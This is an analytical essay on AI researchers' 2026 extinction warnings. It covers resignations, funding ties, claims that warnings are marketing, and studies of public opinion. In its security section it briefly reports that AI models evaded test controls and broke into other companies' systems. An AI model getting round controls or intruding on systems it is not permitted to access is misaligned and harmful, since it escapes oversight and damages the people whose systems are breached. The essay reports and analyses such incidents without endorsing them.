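On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". He said he was leaving the industry.

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not claim it was fake. In Coxon's account, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He no longer accepted the argument "better us than them", and thought that private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone.

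He also anticipated the charge of self-interest. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He said that executives and senior researchers often choose their words to sound sensible in the press, and that he heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, the companies' public warnings understate what their leaders believe. Nobody else can check the conversations he describes, but several colleagues soon supported his account.

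Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment research at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct, and estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to find one. He also said the risk from present models was low, which Common Dreams reported but many others left out.

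Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). The Jerusalem Post reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

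These researchers are far more alarmed than the conference authors, whose median estimate was 5% with no deadline. They may know more, having worked with models that outsiders hadn't seen, or people who fear AI may be more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Marks's remark about seniority fits either explanation. It would also fit a cynical one, since senior employees own the most shares.

Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by 10 September. Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had already given much the same warning to far smaller audiences. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to timing, because Americans had turned against data centres that year. He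 also notes that the size of an audience is not evidence for a claim.

### How officials and security experts responded

Within two days Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and in Britain a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. But in the Trump administration, a senior Pentagon official dismissed the episode as a "doom loop". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury's answer as "We can't pause", because China wouldn't.

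Neither reply from the administration addresses whether Coxon was right. Racing China is a reason to accept a risk, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. The Pentagon was also still fighting Anthropic in court, so its officials had their own reasons to dismiss a warning from Anthropic's staff.

Security experts gave a more useful response. Coxon had told Wired that he spoke out partly because of a July incident in which OpenAI's models got around the controls on a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Scientific American that such cases had "generally been security incidents", and that better security practice was an easier place to start than alignment. He declined to predict the future. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne was more worried, because defenders had learned to deal with human attackers and might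 now face 10,000 agents working together. Hall quotes both in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*.

Security companies also have a commercial interest in how people describe the problem. Still, Dinaburg makes a good point. Defenses that keep out a human intruder also keep out an AI model, whatever its goals. The disagreement is about how long such defenses will work as models improve. Anthropic itself had trouble deciding which kind of problem it had. In July it blamed three break-ins by its own models mainly on badly set up tests. In September, after finding a fourth, it emphasized the models' recklessness more.

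### Marketing before a share sale?

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Coxon resigned, and some critics read the affair as advertising. In their view, 150 million people heard that Anthropic's technology was powerful enough to end the world, and two months later investors rushed to buy its shares.

This would have been a strange way for Anthropic to advertise. A former employee called the company irresponsible, and its head of alignment research admitted that it had no plan for the central problem. Hall remarks that no public relations team would have approved Hubinger's post. Lawyers usually tell companies that are about to sell shares to say as little as possible in public, because a careless remark can delay the sale or lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic may still have benefited from the attention, but that wouldn't show that the company arranged it.

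David Krueger, an AI researcher who has worked on the subject since before OpenAI existed, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false". He also acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He thinks they are frightened of what they are building, want to make a lot of money, and don't believe anyone can stop the race. This is close to Seymour's version of the charge, that the fear is both real and useful, but Krueger thinks the danger is real too.

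Coxon had little to gain from a higher valuation. He told Axios he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, meaning before they became his to keep. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. Coxon had been at the company for only about four months and may have disliked the job, but someone who was merely unhappy would have been tempted to wait another two months. The timing therefore makes his resignation a costly signal, though leaving Anthropic would not affect any shares he may have earned at OpenAI.

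Hubinger's post is harder to weigh. He embarrassed his employer at a delicate moment and could have lost his job, but he kept it, along with whatever shares he owned. Anthropic's staff may have known that the company tolerates this kind of candour, in which case he risked less than an employee elsewhere would have. It is also hard to weigh the support of the 1,171 employees of frontier developers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that July, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support the development of tools for slowing AI down. With so many signatures, it is hard to believe that only a few eccentrics are worried, but the employees gave up almost nothing by signing.

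### Two million dollars for the right to criticise

Daniel Kokotajlo made a clearer sacrifice when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which according to Alexander could have cost him $2 million. He later started a non-profit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

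Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is better evidence of sincerity than Coxon's early exit. People leave jobs for many reasons, but an employee who was just tired of OpenAI would have signed and taken the money. Kokotajlo risked money he already had so that he could speak freely. After journalists revealed the clause that May, OpenAI dropped it and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He seems to have lost little or nothing, but he couldn't have known that when he refused, so it doesn't weaken the evidence.

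| Person | Left | What it cost | What came afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Google, 2023 | A senior post, near the end of his career | Full-time warnings about AI |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Up to $2 million, at risk when he decided | A non-profit that warns about AI |
| Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Leadership of a team that had been denied resources | A similar job at Anthropic |
| Coxon | Anthropic, 2026 | Shares due to vest in two months | Left the industry |

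Leike gave up his job at OpenAI and soon joined a rival developer, so his departure is good evidence of what he thought of OpenAI but weaker evidence that he thought nobody should build such systems.

Even the costliest of these resignations proves only that the person leaving was sincere, and an executive who stays could still be exaggerating. People who resign publicly also don't represent AI employees as a whole. A researcher who thinks the danger is nonsense has no reason to quit over it, and saying so wouldn't attract 150 million views. Thousands of employees saw the same models as Coxon and Kokotajlo and kept their jobs, perhaps because they were less worried, believed they could do more good inside, or wanted their shares.

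### The donors behind the outsiders

Critics have a serious reply to the argument from outsiders. Many of the people who study the risk of human extinction from AI work outside the companies but rely on a few rich donors, some of whom own stakes in AI companies.

The largest donor has been Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic. Another large donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who provides much of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big round of investment in 2021, and Moskovitz also took part.

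Both organisations paid for the 2023 AI Impacts survey, as Grace and colleagues disclose. So people who had invested in one of the companies helped fund the best-known evidence that outsiders share the companies' fear. Other surveys have similar backers. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, supported the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, which found that 111 national security specialists were worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

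AI Impacts replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone. It spent much of the funding on paying respondents so that unworried people would answer too. This is partly persuasive. A donor can influence a survey's questions but can't make thousands of strangers answer 5%. The UCL team also has its own outlook. It set out to test whether the public debate represents researchers' opinions, and it calls its 3% figure a corrective to the field of AI safety.

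The ties go beyond money. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the field's "epistemic culture", the shared habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. They looked at four places where the field forms its views: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people inspired by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, built a community in which moral conviction and claims to knowledge support each other. Its members then took its ideas into jobs in industry, universities and government.

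Christiano's career shows how easily a researcher can move between AI companies, independent research and government. He worked on safety at OpenAI with Amodei, left in 2021 to found a research non-profit, became head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, and joined OpenAI's board in 2026. At different times he could have been listed as an insider, an independent expert or a public official, with much the same opinions throughout. The advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, interviewed Amodei in 2017 for an episode on how to become an AI researcher. Some listeners presumably followed the advice and now work for him or study his company.

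In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that the same network had reached the US government. Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told him that the fellows directed attention towards distant catastrophes and licensing rules that could suit OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy said it played no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows. Horizon said it pursued no particular policies and didn't choose people for their belief in long-term risks.

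Those answers don't rule out influence. A donor who pays for advisers on AI will tend to attract applicants who think AI matters enormously, even without asking what they believe. But while Politico's reporting established that the network had access to lawmakers, it gave much less evidence that the network changed what they did, and Congress passed no licensing law.

It is also unclear that the money buys opinions that suit the companies. Open Philanthropy was for years a major funder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to shut down the work that makes Anthropic valuable. Tallinn signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, two years after investing in Anthropic. Donors like these seem to have funded both safety research and a supposedly careful company because they feared AI. Their investments still give them a reason to prefer some remedies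 to others, and a researcher who depends on their grants might hesitate to conclude that Anthropic should close.

The experts' shared background does make their agreement weaker evidence, since researchers who took the same career advice and apply to the same two funds are not independent witnesses. The conference authors are much more independent, but many have barely considered the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. The people who know the arguments best mostly learned them from one another, and most people outside that circle have never studied them. Hinton and Bengio are valuable witnesses because they are exceptions. Both joined the argument long after they had made their reputations, and against the interest of the field they had helped to create.

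## What news coverage and warnings do to public opinion

Critics think warnings about AI win customers, distract the public and make it easier to pass laws that suit the developers, while defenders think the warnings frighten people away. Researchers can test these claims by asking the people who hear the warnings. Most people hear them through the news, where journalists decide whom to quote.

### Who gets quoted

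In 2018 J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and about one article in eight mentioned Elon Musk. Companies set much of the agenda, mostly through product news, though this was four years before ChatGPT.

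*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) is a much larger study of the years since. It covers 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. The researchers used software to group words that appear in similar contexts, then labelled the groups. Existential risk was one of dozens of topics, along with surgery, racial bias, smart speakers, job losses and the Hollywood strike.

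So the threat of extinction has not pushed everything else out of the news. But the search terms included "bot" and "autonomous vehicle", which would bring in many articles about gadgets regardless of what executives said. Anthis and colleagues also didn't count whom journalists quoted, so their study doesn't show whether industry's share of the sources has changed since 2018. They cite a 2017 analysis of 30 years of New York Times coverage, in which Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz found growing concern about losing control of AI. That analysis was published six years before the two open letters.

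Famous technologists' reputations give them a prominent place in the media. *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT became a craze, examines company websites and the posts of these figures. It attributes the craze to media spectacle and the opportunism of some private actors. Because it focuses on prominent voices, it can't show how much of the coverage they account for.

Journalists now also report the accusation that AI companies' warnings are self-interested. In May 2026 the BBC published "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Many readers therefore see the warnings and the accusation together.

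Warnings can also change as people pass them on. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may shorten "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation" to "Superintelligence is coming", which excites investors and entrepreneurs. They cite Altman, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most persistent advocates of slowing AI down, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If they are right, a sincere warning could promote AI against the speaker's wishes. They present this mechanism as plausible but did not test it.

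### Three experiments with headlines

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran the best test of whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

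In each experiment, some people read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the prose was similar across topics.

In February, participants rated how likely AI was to cause various harms or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question mixed up several things, so in May they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant it would be. In June they asked the February question and both May questions.

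If headlines about extinction distract people from present harms, people who read them should give those harms lower ratings. The table shows how much the headlines changed the average rating. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four would pass the usual statistical test by luck even if the headlines had no effect, so the last column uses a stricter test that accounts for this.

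| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
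| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. In February they also raised concern about present harms, the opposite of what the theory that extinction warnings distract from those harms predicts. The only result that fits the theory is from May, when people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, but that effect disappeared in June with a larger sample.

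People thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange because existential harms threaten humanity's survival. Perhaps many people gave everything a high score or didn't picture what the words meant.

Participants saw five headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show how years of such headlines affect opinion. Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of alertness to present ones, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

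The results also don't apply to governments or foundations. A person can worry more about many problems at once, but a committee with ten days for hearings has to choose its subjects, and a foundation that spends more on one problem has less for the others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts them with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

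Swoboda and colleagues found little sign of such an effect on politicians, but they looked at only a few cases. Researchers could count the hearings, staff and grants devoted to each kind of harm before and after spring 2023, but the results would be hard to interpret because ChatGPT had drawn attention to every kind of harm only months earlier.

### Longer warnings

Hoes and Gilardi's participants read for a few minutes at most. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages to read and questioned them before and after. They wanted to know whether writers mislead people by describing AI as if it had a mind. In one version of a text, participants read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while another version used the phrase "the mechanisms behind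 them".

The wording had little or no effect on the 718 people who read these texts, and it didn't change how they divided the blame for an accident between the user, the developer and the AI itself. This is modest evidence against some critics' suspicion that companies escape blame by talking about their products as independent beings, though it covers only the effect of a single reading.

What a text warned about mattered more than its style. Another 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risk, one of which compared AI's coming power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they were less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe. They blamed developers about as much as before. The results were too uncertain to show whether they had become more afraid of losing control of AI, although the articles were about a closely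 related subject.

Hou and colleagues found very strong evidence that people's views of AI's effect on society changed. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if views had changed as if they hadn't. For safety testing the figure was 37, but that result is less reliable than it looks because people answered different questions about testing before and after reading. The study also compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, so part of any change may come from taking the survey twice.

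The warning left these readers thinking worse of AI and trusting its safety tests less. If ordinary customers react the same way, warnings are poor advertising. But the articles weren't company announcements, and nobody asked the readers whether they would buy anything.

A live event can also change minds. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then answered objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. Soares and Kestin reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

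Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar rose from about 50% to about 70%. The rise looks large because people chose from broad ranges, and the median moved up by one range. The average rose by only six percentage points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Newcomers' estimates changed the most.

| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
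|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers may have moved most because the arguments were new to them, or because they couldn't see the flaws. The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to show which explanation is right. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, there was no comparison group, and one of the researchers was the speaker. Before he began, 93% of the audience already agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction. By comparison, 70% of American voters agreed with it in a national poll in July 2023, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey.

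### Frightening people without moving them

People can agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority without doing anything about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to produce a public movement. They work for campaign groups and a think tank that want stronger rules on AI, and they accept that the danger is real, so they had no obvious motive to find that the warnings don't work.

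They give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid progress feel unrealistic. And they engage most with things they can connect to their own lives, which is hard with a machine takeover. One AI professional whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed similarly said he would "switch off completely" at words like "catastrophic".

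In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about extinction did worst overall, and worst or second worst in most age and political groups.

This method ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade people. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can give a whole theme a low ranking, as the researchers think happened with mental health. The researchers asked people what they found compelling but didn't check whether anyone later signed a petition or called a politician.

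Their data on internet searches come closer to measuring behaviour. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after both open letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. These stories seem to have prompted people to search for regulation, which executives' warnings had not done. But the data end before Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, which drew far more attention.

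It is harder to say whether fear of extinction has been growing. A paper by Trippenbach and colleagues reports that about 60% of people have consistently been concerned about losing control of AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the share fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Both cite the Seismic Foundation, where two of the paper's authors work. Different questions might explain the gap, but neither figure is a safe basis for claims about a trend.

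An economic argument suggests that such warnings could even discourage efforts to prevent extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models how people weigh the present against the future. In the model, the risk of one's own death matters less than the risk of extinction, because children can enjoy what their parents save, but nobody inherits anything after extinction. Someone who expects a 1% chance of extinction every year should see about a 60% chance that anyone will be alive in 50 years to benefit from a sacrifice made today. At 5% a year, the chance falls to 8%. The paper concludes that a greater threat makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in avoiding it. This conclusion comes from theory, and the paper did not test it on people who had read warnings.

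If warnings of extinction don't mobilise voters, they are a bad way to build public pressure for the regulation that, on the capture theory, companies want. They would suit a company that wanted to look responsible without prompting any laws. But such a company would have kept quiet about job losses, the theme that did best in the test, and executives have talked about them a great deal. Altman and Amodei softened their forecasts about jobs only in 2026.

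### The missing experiment

Commentators often treat the advertising theory as if somebody had already tested it. The State of AI called the 2023 statement on extinction one of the sharpest marketing moves in the industry's history and wrote, "The warning was the demo." A writer for Fast Company Middle East responded to similar warnings by asking whether the companies' marketers were letting "fear and doom" define their brands.

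No published experiment appears to have tested whether a developer's warning makes people think its AI is more capable, trust the company more, or want to buy its products or shares. Hoes and Gilardi came close, finding that extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. That is the first step in the theory, but people could believe it without thinking AI would be good at office work. In May they also asked how powerful people thought AI was, but their article gives no result for that question.

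The evidence on warnings attached to a product is better. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, and others saw a banner warning that it might flatter them. One version of the banner also described the possible effects.

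The basic notice changed nothing. Both warnings about flattery slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their intention to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals' answers vary). The labels also did little to stop people from taking the chatbot's advice.

This fits the view that warnings put customers off, but flattery is an embarrassing fault, and a danger that makes a product look powerful could have the opposite effect. A proper test would need both kinds of warning. Researchers could show people an announcement of the same new model and vary one passage at random:

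| Passage added to the announcement | What it is for |
|---|---|
| None | A baseline |
| The company boasts that this is the most capable model ever | Shows what boasting does without danger |
| The company warns that such models could end humanity | Tests the advertising theory |
| The company warns that the model invents facts | Tests a danger that makes the product look bad |
| A university researcher warns that such models could end humanity | Shows whether it matters who gives the warning |

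Everyone would then estimate how well the model could do some ordinary tasks and say how much they trusted the company. They would also divide a small sum of real money between cash, a subscription to the model and shares in the company, because people spend imaginary money more freely. If the warning about humanity attracted more money than the plain announcement, the critics would be right that fear brings in customers and investors. But if the boast attracted just as much as the warning, the mention of danger would be adding nothing.

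Asking participants about a rival's model would test whether fear of AI helps sell only the products of a company that seems careful. If so, a warning should help the company that gives it and hurt its rivals. Participants should include the general public as well as business buyers and investors, whom the warnings supposedly impress.

Such effects may be small, so the experiment would have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each group is:

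people per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.1, about the size of the weaker effects of the chatbot labels, would require about 1,600 people per group. The total of 8,000 is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The experiment would be cheap compared with almost anything else in this industry, and a frontier developer could already have run one privately. The results would show whether the warnings hurt the developers that issue them, but not what executives believe.

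### A public that dislikes AI

Polls show that the industry is unpopular, though they can't replace that experiment. A 2026 NBC News poll found that 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*). In another survey, which Platformer reported on in April 2026, most voters thought that AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would be mostly harmful. AI was also gaining importance among voters faster than any other issue.

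More people distrust AI developers than trust them. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 42% said AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% said they do.

Distrust could hurt AI companies by increasing public support for regulation. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 to study who wants AI regulated. People who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support slowing or banning advanced AI, and people who saw more risk were more inclined to. These are correlations, and trust may not be what lowers support for regulation, since people who already dislike regulation may think better of companies.

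None of these polls shows that executives' warnings made the public hostile. Angelo also mentions rising electricity bills and dangers to children, and people had other reasons to dislike AI, such as data centres near their homes and a sense that technology companies do as they please. Women and poorer people were more worried than average in the Seismic survey, though everyone had heard the same executives. The warnings probably contributed something, since readers in Hou and colleagues' study thought worse of AI after reading a few pages, but how much is unknown.

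### Calls for a different tone

Early on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. According to the criminal complaint, he then drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside. Investigators found a manifesto that warned of human extinction caused by AI. A few days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, leaving a note that read "no data centers".

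Altman responded in a post the same day, calling fear of AI "justified" and asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. He criticised both "doomers" and people who promise everyone a beach house, and said that AI companies needed to do a much better job of explaining why AI would be good for families and society.

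Platformer, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that Altman and his fellow chief executives had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. It said voters had begun to believe them, and that asking for calm now seemed odd. The column condemned the attacks and did not blame Altman for them, but it objected that OpenAI was asking people to rely on democracy while backing an Illinois bill that would limit its liability when its models caused serious harm.

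One man's manifesto can show what he feared but not where he got the idea, which could have come from Altman, from campaigners who want OpenAI closed, or from a film. Still, OpenAI's leaders evidently thought by then that frightening talk was hurting the industry. If they had ever considered it good for business, they had changed their minds, or at least wanted their competitors to stop.

The competitor they had most in mind was Anthropic. In a memo to staff that month, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote that Anthropic's story relied on "fear, restriction" and the belief that AI belongs in the hands of a small elite. She predicted that OpenAI's "positive message will win over time". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called her description of Anthropic a caricature.

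Dresser's job was to sell AI, and she treated fear as a rival's weakness, which is the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts. But she was also trying to encourage her staff, and Anthropic's most recently reported revenue was higher than OpenAI's, at a rate of $30 billion a year against $25 billion. Dresser said that Anthropic's accounting inflated its figure by about $8 billion, which would put OpenAI ahead. Even by her figures, Anthropic, a company known for its warnings, had nearly caught up with OpenAI while the public was turning against AI.
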